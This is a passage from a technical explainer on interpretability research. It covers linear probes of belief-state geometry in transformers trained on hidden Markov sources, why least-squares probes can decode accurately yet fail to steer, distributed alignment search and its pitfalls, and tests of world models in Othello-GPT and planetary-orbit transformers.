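However, the planes were not at right angles. The smaller angle between them averaged 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 for unrelated planes in the same space, and each plane contained some information about the other timer. Two quantities can therefore be separately accessible even if their subspaces are not orthogonal.

They also tested whether the timers' contributions simply add up. For each of the nine combinations of timer values, they took the average activation $\mu(a,b)$ and fitted

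$$\mu(a,b) = m + u_a + v_b + \epsilon_{ab}.$$

The interaction $\epsilon_{ab}$ accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance between the averages. An exactly additive representation would give about 5 per cent from sampling noise alone. A joint representation with a separate orthogonal direction for each combination would give 50 per cent, because four of its eight dimensions are interactions. The models' representations are therefore much closer to factored than to joint, though not exactly factored. It is less clear whether the models use the planes. When the researchers moved activations from one language-timer value to another, the decoded value changed as intended. However, the effect on the models' predictions was no more specific to language than the effect of a matched change to the topic timer.

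### One source chosen at the start

In another kind of combination, one of several generators produces the whole sequence, and the observer doesn't know which. Such a mixture is nonergodic, meaning that no single sequence, however long, shows all of the source's possible behavior. Simplex compares this to a language model's training data, in which a text may come from Reddit, Wikipedia or a Python program. To predict well, the observer has to infer which generator is active and what state it is in.

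The HMM for a mixture contains the states of all its generators but allows no moves between them. For two generators, the matrix for token $x$ is

$$T^{(x)} = \begin{pmatrix} T_1^{(x)} & 0 \\ 0 & T_2^{(x)} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $w_k$ be the observer's probability that generator $k$ is active, and let $\eta_k$ be her belief about its state if it is. Her full belief is the list $(w_1\eta_1, w_2\eta_2)$. When token $x$ arrives, the usual update multiplies each block by its own matrix, which gives $w_k \eta_k T_k^{(x)}$. The entries of $\eta_k T_k^{(x)}$ add up to $p_k$, the probability that generator $k$ gave to $x$, so this block equals $w_k p_k \eta_k'$, where $\eta_k'$ is the updated belief for generator $k$ alone. Dividing by the sum of all the entries gives

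$$(w_1'\eta_1',\; w_2'\eta_2'), \qquad w_k' = \frac{w_k p_k}{\sum_j w_j p_j}.$$

After each token, the belief about each generator's hidden state changes as if that generator were the only one. A generator gains weight if it predicted the token better than the others did.

For example, take an equal mixture of the two versions of Mess3 from earlier sections, one with $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$ and the other with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Both give the first A a probability of 1/3, so the weights stay at one half. The first version then gives a second A a probability of 0.674, and the other gives it 0.392. After two As, the weights are 0.632 and 0.368, and the full belief is

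$$(0.616,\ 0.008,\ 0.008,\ 0.270,\ 0.049,\ 0.049).$$

These six probabilities vary in five dimensions, while a distribution over three tokens varies in only two. The mixture therefore separates beliefs from next-token predictions, which a single Mess3 cannot do.

The three entries for one generator are a point in its usual triangle, multiplied by that generator's weight. As the weight falls towards zero, the triangle shrinks to a point, so the possible positions form a cone with a triangular cross-section. For two Mess3 generators, the theory predicts two cones filled with fractals, and one cone's triangle grows as the other's shrinks.

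Inferring which generator is active also affects the prediction loss. Simplex considers 29 coins whose chances of heads run in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30. If the active coin is fair, an ideal observer's loss on the first flip is 1 bit. Whichever side comes up, the observer then gives that side a probability of 0.656 on the next flip, and the expected loss rises to 1.07 bits. It returns to 1 bit only as more flips reveal that the coin is fair. Simplex found this temporary rise in trained networks too, so an experimenter can use the loss to check for this inference before fitting any probe.

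In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai trained four-layer transformers on an equal mixture of two Mess3 generators. The generators share an alphabet, so no single token reveals which one is active. Each sequence has a start marker followed by 127 tokens. A linear map from the residual stream to the six-entry beliefs had an R² of about 0.985 on held-out sequences, and the plots showed the two cones. The R² for an untrained network was about 0.45.

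The probe's score on the untrained network is well below the 0.8 or more expected for a single Mess3, probably because identifying the generator requires evidence from many tokens and an untrained network mostly preserves the recent ones. Training therefore accounts for much more of the score here than it does for a single Mess3. Ray and colleagues don't report a probe of the raw token history, which would be a stricter baseline than an untrained network. They describe their results as initial.

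They also point out that a network could encode the same information by storing each generator's belief at full size and the weights separately, which would also take 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 dimensions. The scaled version follows from assuming that updates are linear apart from the division by the total, and that the network reads its predictions linearly from the belief. An experimenter can compare the two by fitting one probe to the scaled beliefs and another to the unscaled beliefs and weights. In the scaled version, an unlikely generator's belief almost disappears from the activations. This matches Ray and colleagues' finding that fewer principal components were enough to explain the variance when they kept only sequences that left little doubt about the generator.

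The predicted shapes appeared most clearly when the network's initial weights were small, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Ray and colleagues suggest that small initial weights put the network in the rich regime, where training substantially changes the features it computes. With large initial weights, a network can instead learn in the lazy regime, by making small adjustments to features that were random at the start. The geometry therefore depends on the initial weights as well as the source, so a poor fit in one network may be due to those weights.

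### Sources that no finite HMM can generate

Some sources have simple update rules but no HMM with finitely many states. A generalised HMM can describe many of them. It uses the same update rule and the same formula for the probability of a sequence, $\eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_k)} \mathbf{1}$, but the entries of $\eta$ and the matrices may be any real numbers. The column vector $\mathbf{1}$ need not consist of ones, but it must satisfy $T\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ and $\eta\mathbf{1} = 1$, where $T$ is the sum of the token matrices. No sequence may have a negative probability. The state vector still determines the probabilities of all future sequences, but its entries need not be probabilities, so it need not lie in a simplex.

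Bloch Walk is an example. Riechers and colleagues describe its state with two coordinates, $b_x$ and $b_z$, which both start at zero and stay inside a disc of radius 1. With their settings, the four tokens have probabilities of

$$0.25 \pm 0.069\,b_z \ \text{ (tokens 0 and 1)}, \qquad 0.25 \pm 0.069\,b_x \ \text{ (tokens 2 and 3)}.$$

A 0 at the start moves the state to $b_x = 0$, $b_z = 0.275$. If a 2 follows, the state becomes $b_x = 0.275$, $b_z = -0.264$, which makes a 1 more likely than a 0.

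No finite HMM can generate Bloch Walk, because its states would have to be the corners of a polygon that every update maps into itself, like the triangle for the rival HMM for Mess3. In suitable coordinates, a 0 followed by a 2 rotates the disc by about 177.7 degrees, an irrational fraction of a full turn. A rotation preserves area, so a polygon that it maps into itself must land exactly on itself, with each corner on a corner. Enough repetitions would then return every corner to its starting point, which is impossible under an irrational rotation.

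The disc is a slice through the possible states of a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, and one qubit is enough to generate Bloch Walk. The network only has to store two ordinary numbers, and nothing quantum happens in it.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on Mess3, Bloch Walk and two further sources, FRDN and Moon. FRDN has a small quantum generator but no finite HMM. Moon has neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum generator, but a three-dimensional generalised HMM can generate it. All the networks had four layers with 64 activations each and took eight-token sequences as input. The probe used the combined activations from all four layers and recovered the predicted shapes in all 16 networks.

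The alternative target described earlier, built from the last three tokens, has 64 states for Bloch Walk. The researchers compared the fits by calculating the cosine of the angle between every pair of beliefs, first for the exact beliefs and then for the probe's estimates. For transformers and LSTMs, the two sets of cosines agreed with an R² of at least 0.99 when the target was the small generalised HMM. When the targets were the finite approximations, the R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon.

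Like the distances for RRXOR, these cosines give mostly the same information as the probe's fit. As for Mess3, the low scores are evidence against a simple store of three-token combinations, but they don't rule out every finite model. A polygon with enough corners approximates a disc, and beliefs over the states of an HMM built from it would map linearly to nearly the right points. Over only eight tokens, a large enough HMM could match Bloch Walk exactly. The experimenter therefore has to count dimensions as well as fit a probe, as with separate parts. The five-part experiment helps here because each Bloch Walk part took up no more than about four dimensions.

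The sources also differ in how hard they are to fit by chance. In FRDN and Moon, one token resets the state completely. After a reset, the state in FRDN depends only on how many tokens have followed, while in Moon it depends only on how many of each kind have followed.

| Source | Tokens | Dimensions of the belief | Upper limit on different beliefs within eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 2 | 9,840 |
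| Bloch Walk | 4 | 2 | 13,121 |
| FRDN | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Moon | 3 | 2 | 80 |

With 256 inputs, the probe could fit 16 or even 80 tight clusters perfectly, so FRDN and Moon have the same weakness as RRXOR. Bloch Walk avoids this problem because order matters and no token resets it. However, its next-token probabilities determine its belief, as they do for Mess3. Of the four sources, only FRDN has beliefs that contain more than the next-token distribution, and it is also the easiest to fit by chance. The mixture of two Mess3 generators has neither weakness, so it is a stronger test of whether networks represent beliefs about the whole future.

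## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

All the probe scores so far come from reading activations without changing them, so they can't show whether the network uses the beliefs. Testing that requires interventions.

### Steering with a probe

The experimenter starts with a fitted probe, $\hat{b} = Wa + c$, and picks a new belief $b_{\text{new}}$. She then adds to the activation the smallest vector that makes the probe return that belief,

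$$\Delta a = W^{+}(b_{\text{new}} - \hat{b}),$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The rest of the network runs as usual from the changed activation, and the rules of the source give the output that should follow.

After Mess3 emits a single A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) and the next-token distribution is (0.674, 0.163, 0.163). If the experimenter changes the probe's reading to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), the belief after A, B, the network's prediction should become (0.348, 0.504, 0.148). If the prediction doesn't change, the squared error is about 0.22. Emneby and colleagues call the average of such errors the intervention loss, and they call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that this loss is low.

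### Distributed alignment search

A failed intervention is ambiguous. The network may not use the belief, or it may use it along directions other than the ones the experimenter pushed. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), helps to tell these apart because it learns the directions from the results of interventions:

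1. Run the network on two sequences, a recipient and a donor, and record both activations.
2. Choose a subspace, and replace the part of the recipient's activation that lies in it with the donor's part. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the new activation is $a_r + QQ^\top(a_d - a_r)$. This swap is called an interchange intervention.
3. Run the rest of the network, and compare the output with the correct output for a recipient whose hidden quantity had the donor's value.
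4. Adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to reduce the error, leave the network's own weights alone, and repeat with many pairs.

The test involves no decoding. For Mess3, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search for a plane, because the beliefs vary in two dimensions. They treated the ideal next-token distribution for the donor's belief as the correct output.

A subspace can pass this test and still encode something other than the hypothesised quantity. In the 2023 experiments, DAS found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, but that representation turned out to consist of representations of the individual words.

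### An accurate probe that steers nothing

Emneby and colleagues compared three planes in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained, all at the site after the final layer normalisation. One plane came from a least-squares probe, one from DAS and one from a ridge probe. They fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They steered from three starting beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, to 496 target beliefs spread evenly over the triangle.

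| Mess3 | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the plane | Angle to the DAS plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The least-squares probe's error in decoding the beliefs is about 1/40 of the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss is about 110 times higher. Steering along the least-squares probe's plane has almost no effect on the output. If the most likely state in the starting beliefs had a probability of 0.8, a network whose output never changed would have a loss of about 0.22. The ridge probe's intervention loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.025 in each token's probability.

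The variances explain why the edit can have so little effect. The activations hardly vary along the least-squares plane, so the probe needs enormous weights to turn those tiny differences into beliefs, and a tiny edit is then enough to change its reading. Changing the reading by a given amount takes an edit roughly 20,000 times smaller for the least-squares probe than for the ridge probe.

A test on held-out sequences would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers fitted both probes on part of the sequences and tested them on the rest, the least-squares probe still decoded better, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe. Steering with the least-squares probe still had no effect.

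One principal component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Layer normalisation fixes the mean of each vector before the gain and offset, so one direction can vary only through rounding, and this component is probably that direction. It contributes nothing to the probe's accuracy, but most of the edit lies along it. The whole result might therefore come from this numerical accident. To check for hidden effects among the heavily weighted components, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS inside the span of the seven heaviest, which hold over 99.9 per cent of the squared weight, and found no direction there that affected the output.

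### Why quiet directions get large weights

The reason lies in the arithmetic of regression. Along the principal components, the activation coordinates are uncorrelated with each other, so the fit splits into a separate problem for each component. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of activation $j$ along one component and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. A ridge probe with penalty $\lambda$ picks the weight $w$ that minimises

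$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing through by the number of activations $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the least-squares weight.

In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target will have a nonzero covariance with it, typically about $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate along that direction and of the target. With 8,000 activations, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_v = 0.001$, this chance covariance is about 0.000011. Least squares divides it by the coordinate's variance, 0.000001, which gives a weight of about 11. Ridge regression with $\lambda/n = 1$ adds 1 to the divisor, which reduces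 the weight to about 0.000011.

If we add a direction that the network does use, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.8 with the target, its covariance with the target is 1.6.

| Direction | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight, $\lambda/n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Used, standard deviation 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated, standard deviation 0.001 | 11 | 0.000011 |

The penalty shrinks the useful weight by a fifth and the useless one by a factor of a million. Without the penalty, the useless weight barely affects the least-squares probe's readings, since a weight of 11 on a coordinate that varies by 0.001 adds only about 0.01 to them. But it leaves that probe's weight vector pointing 88 degrees away from the direction the network uses. An edit along this vector that raises the reading by 1 moves the used coordinate by only 0.003, whereas raising the reading by 1 through that coordinate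 alone would mean moving it by 2.5.

Statisticians have known since 1970 that least squares is unstable along low-variance directions, but they usually worry that this will cause poor predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues point out that the same instability can spoil an intervention even when predictions on new data are excellent. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so even a high-variance direction gets no weight if it is unrelated to the target.

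### Why the Mess3 result needs another explanation

Emneby and colleagues fitted the Mess3 probe to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so the covariances are exact and sampling noise can't explain the result. The formula still applies, because a small covariance, whatever its cause, produces a large weight when the variance is even smaller. Emneby and colleagues don't determine what causes the covariance in this case.

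After the final normalisation, only the unembedding uses the activation. It produces three scores, and adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only two of the 64 directions can therefore affect the output at this point, and any plane that steers well has to overlap with them. The other 62 may hold weak traces of earlier computation, which a least-squares probe can combine into an accurate belief even though the network no longer uses them.

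The two directions that matter carry log-probabilities, which are not quite linear in the belief. For example, if the other two states share the remaining probability equally, raising the probability of state 1 from 0.1 to 0.5 should raise the log-odds of A over B by 1.29, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should add only 1.11. An edit along a straight line changes the log-odds in equal steps, so some of the remaining intervention loss can be removed only by steering along a curve. This would also explain why the ridge and DAS planes give visibly distorted triangles. The planes' decoding errors of 0.003 to 0.004 are in the range expected from a linear readout of exact log-probabilities.

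So the directions that have an effect give a worse picture of the fractal than the directions that have none. The steering result also can't distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions, because in Mess3 each determines the other, and a change at this site can't influence later positions. A full test of whether the network uses beliefs would change the activation at an earlier layer and check predictions several tokens later, preferably on RRXOR, where different beliefs share a next-token distribution.

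### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second experiment tests a layer in the middle of a language model, with much more of the network still to run after it. Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts saying that a named person "was born in 19", and probed layer 8 at the last token of the name for the person's birth year. All the people were born between 1900 and 1999, so the next digit gives the decade. In each intervention, they copied the value along one direction from one person's activation (the donor's) into another's, then measured how far the predicted decade was from the donor's.

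| Llama-2-7B | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

With no intervention, the intervention loss is also 13.7, a typical error of about 3.7 decades. The ridge probe reduces this to about 2.7 decades and DAS to about 2.5, so control is only partial, even along the directions DAS selects for it. Variance alone doesn't explain why the ridge direction works, since that direction has little overlap with the top principal component, which has about 6,700 times as much variance.

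DAS is trained on the intervention loss, so its good steering is unsurprising. It is more informative that a ridge probe's direction is within 26 degrees of the DAS direction, because the probe was fitted only to decode, with interventions used only to choose its penalty. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The similar agreement on Mess3 is weaker evidence, because any plane that steers well at that site must be close to the same two directions.

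Here held-out data did reveal the problem. On an 80/20 split, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. Ordinary overfitting explains the whole increase. By a standard approximation, a least-squares fit with $d$ weights and $n$ examples has a fitting error of $1 - d/n$ times the true noise and a test error of about $n/(n-d)$ times it. The fitting error of 0.067 on all 8,000 prompts implies noise of about 0.14, which gives a predicted held-out error of 0.38, the same as the measured value.

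If that is right, a least-squares probe with unlimited prompts would reach an error of 0.14, half the ridge probe's. Some of the information in the quiet directions is then probably real, and sampling noise is only part of the explanation here too. The covariances are consistent with this. Of the 4,096 principal components, 120 have a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, whereas noise alone would produce about 11. Many of the other 3,976 could also have small but real covariances. A DAS search over the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights found nothing that affected the output, but those components hold only about a third of the squared weight.

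### What changes for the earlier results

The original Mess3 fit still shows that the beliefs are linearly decodable, but it doesn't show where in the residual stream the network represents the beliefs it uses. The plane that Shai and colleagues projected onto is a poor guide to that. Conclusions drawn from the directions of any unpenalised probe have the same weakness, including those based on the subspaces that Shai and colleagues propose taking from probe weights when the parts of a source influence each other. With a least-squares probe, the angles between these subspaces could mostly reflect directions that the network never uses. Results from principal components don't have this problem, because the components follow the variance of the activations rather than dividing by it.

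Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one with the lowest intervention loss. The common practice of choosing by held-out decoding error would have selected the inert probe on Mess3. Their proof shows that least squares tends to pick up low-variance, irrelevant directions, but it doesn't show that a ridge probe will find the directions the network uses. The evidence for that comes from two networks and only from continuous targets, while most probes in language research are classifiers.

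Penalising a probe's weights doesn't remove the need for interventions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that drove the model's answers. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, against 6 per cent for features aligned only with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The probe had found some of the features the model uses, but its weights alone could not show which ones.

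Each subspace should have one score for how well a probe can decode the hidden states from it and another for how much the network uses it, as in the patching experiments on pretrained models in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*.

### When a successful intervention misleads

An intervention can also work for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues gave a minimal example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A network copies its input $x$ to the output by way of three hidden units:

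| Hidden unit | Value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | $x$ | 1 |

Only $h_3$ normally contributes to the output. Suppose we replace the activation's component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with its value from a donor input $x'$. This adds $(x'-x)/2$ to both units. $h_1$ has no connection to the output, but $h_2$, which is normally zero, now adds $2 \times (x'-x)/2$, changing the output from $x$ to exactly $x'$. The intervention therefore succeeds even though this direction plays no part in the network's normal operation.

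To detect this, the experimenter removes the part of the direction that later weights map to zero and repeats the swap with what remains. In the example only $h_2$ remains, which is zero for every input, so the swap has no effect, which shows that the original result was an illusion. The check would be easy at the Mess3 site, because the directions that don't affect the output can be calculated exactly from the unembedding matrix. Researchers still disagree about how often such dormant pathways explain results in real models.

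DAS is particularly exposed to this problem because it searches for whatever changes the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine why, in published results, a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than the whole activation does. In one case from 2024, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8 per cent, while copying the whole state scored 100. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, DAS will favour such parts. With cross-entropy as the objective, the learned direction in one small language model moved the output about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training for the correct size of effect removed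 most of the excess.

Emneby and colleagues trained DAS on the squared distance to a known correct output. This penalises overshooting, which should therefore affect their results less. Copying the donor's whole activation would still be a useful reference and needs no training. At the Mess3 site, it would reproduce the donor's prediction exactly.

A related risk is that the network never produces the edited activation by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that three common intervention methods, including DAS, produce activations that measurably depart from the natural distribution. Such a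 departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normal inputs do not activate, or changes behaviour in situations the experimenter did not test.

Belief steering has a similar problem. In the version of Mess3 used here, state 1 always has a probability of at least 0.374 after an A. If an experimenter then changes the belief to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) but leaves the rest of the activation alone, the new belief may contradict the network's record of the last token. Emneby and colleagues kept all their targets inside the triangle, but their even grid also covers the gaps in the fractal, which no sequence reaches. Swapping the beliefs of two real sequences that end in the same token would avoid both problems.

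### Testing a model by retraining it

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for hidden structure without looking at activations at all. They reason that a network that has learned the states behind its data should generalise along those states when it learns something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe, which is not a probe in the sense used so far, works as follows for a source with finitely many states:

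1. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the trained network on a small set of sequences with these labels.
3. Record its answers on other sequences.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

Two scores summarise the answers. One measures how consistently sequences in the same state get the same answer, and the other how well sequences in different states get different answers. Both are 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one. A network that gave every sequence the same answer would do well on the first score and badly on the second, so neither is enough alone.

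They applied this to a walker on a line of five positions and to Othello. On the line, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same architecture without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it more inclined to generalise by the state of the board. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. The distinction between a board and its legal moves is the same as that between a belief and a next-token distribution, and here the evidence favours the coarser option, the legal moves.

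In their best-known experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force vectors from a small share of labelled points, but its predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force across many systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

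That comparison is not entirely fair, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from positions. The force-vector test avoids this problem by rescaling the forces within each orbit. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, and that network did no better.

### Kepler, Newton and the replies

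Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues prepared the data. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens, and each token started with a random vector, so the vectors initially contained no information about which positions were close together. In the released model, a linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing distances. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could attend to.

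| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They conclude that a network with a long context fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one with a short context computes forces, as Newton did. If so, the original network may have learned a different world model from the one it was tested for. The long-context networks also predicted better than the short-context ones.

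However, all of this evidence comes from linear probes, without interventions, and a high score for force is partly built in. Over a short time step, Newton's law says that

$$r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1} \approx (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{F}{m}.$$

The force on a planet is therefore close to a weighted sum of two past positions and the next one. A network that holds the two past positions and accurately predicts the next has nearly everything a linear probe needs to recover the force, even if the network never computes it. The probe for the belief in Mess3 has the same weakness, because good prediction alone guarantees it a high score.

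Another objection is that poor adaptation may result more from fine-tuning than from what the network has learned. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. A network trained on all seven tasks laid out the cities as a recognisable world map, visible even in the principal components of its activations. Park then fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on some tasks, such as angles between cities, it could use the new cities in other tasks as well. Fine-tuning on distances didn't carry over to other tasks. When distance was part of a two-task mixture, the new cities ended up off the map, and a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced them by almost ten times as much as after mixtures without distance. A network can therefore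 have a good map in normal operation without gradient descent using it to learn something new. Failing Vafa and colleagues' test doesn't prove that a network has no world model, but it is a practical warning for anyone who plans to fine-tune it.

Changes to training can improve adaptation while keeping next-token prediction. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave a similar planetary transformer positions relative to the star and added a training objective that links changes in its activations to the planet's movement. They then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. The average cosine between predicted and true force directions (1 would be perfect) was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain version. The new version did better in 13 of 16 cases, but the comparison uses a single pretraining run, and the predicted directions were still far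 from those given by Newton's law.

RRXOR would be a good source for the same kind of test. An experimenter could give each of its 36 beliefs a random label, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and check which labels it gives to the ten beliefs that all give even odds for the next token. The network would learn separate labels for these ten if it generalised by belief, but would tend to give them all the same label if it generalised by next-token prediction.

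## When the hidden state is not linear in the chosen coordinates

A linear probe tests both whether a transformer's activations encode a hidden state and whether they encode it linearly in the coordinates the experimenter chose. If the fit fails, the network may not encode the state, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong coordinates.

With two hidden states, an observer's belief is a single number. It can be written as the probability $p$ of state 1 or as the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and each determines the other.

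| Probability of state 1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

The log-odds rise down the table in nearly equal steps of 2.2 and 2.4, while the probability rises by 0.4 and then by only 0.09. If a network stores the log-odds along one direction, the best linear probe for the probability would return 0.56, 0.79 and 1.04 for these three beliefs, with an R² of 0.87, even though the activations contain the belief exactly.

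For some sources, log-odds are better coordinates than probabilities. If the hidden state never changes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each token, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. For example, if a token is nine times as likely in state 1, seeing it twice raises the observer's probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.988, adding 2.2 to the log-odds each time. Attention is well suited to adding up separate contributions like these. In a source like Mess3, where the state can change between tokens, the sum is no longer exact, and the update rule is linear in the probabilities apart from the division at the end.

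The choice between probabilities and log-odds matters mainly when beliefs are near certainty. For probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a straight line fits the log-odds with an R² above 0.999, so we can't tell which form a network uses if the source always leaves its observer uncertain. The type of probe also matters, because a least-squares probe for beliefs fits probabilities as a linear function of the activations, whereas a softmax classifier fits log-odds that way.

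### The Othello board

The best-known case of wrong coordinates comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token represents the square just played, and the data contain no explicit labels for the board or the discs' colours.

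On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so memorising games can't explain the result.

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, so an ideal observer's belief is always at a corner of the simplex. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to label each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

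"Emergent World Representations" also showed that its Othello network uses the board state found by the nonlinear probe. The experiment adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe output a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the adjustment, the average was 2.68. For altered boards that no legal game can reach, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

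Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the error rates at the best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
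| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tried | 0.4% |

Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is "mine" when $m = ct$ is +1, and since $t^2 = 1$, we also have $c = mt$. If the activations carry $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, recovering the colour requires multiplying the two, which a nonlinear probe can learn to do but a linear probe can't.

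The 25 per cent error is about what this explanation predicts. Averaged over a game, roughly half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Separate linear probes for odd and even moves would have recovered black and white, because "mine" always means the same colour within each group.

The new labels also simplified interventions. Nanda and colleagues added one probe direction to the activation at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for the player-relative board succeed even in a one-layer Othello-GPT.

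In hindsight the labels are natural, because the rules are the same for both players, but it is less clear what "natural" means in general. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law. The retraining test of Vafa and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two sequences lead to the same state, not on how anyone describes that state.

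### A board or a set of rules?

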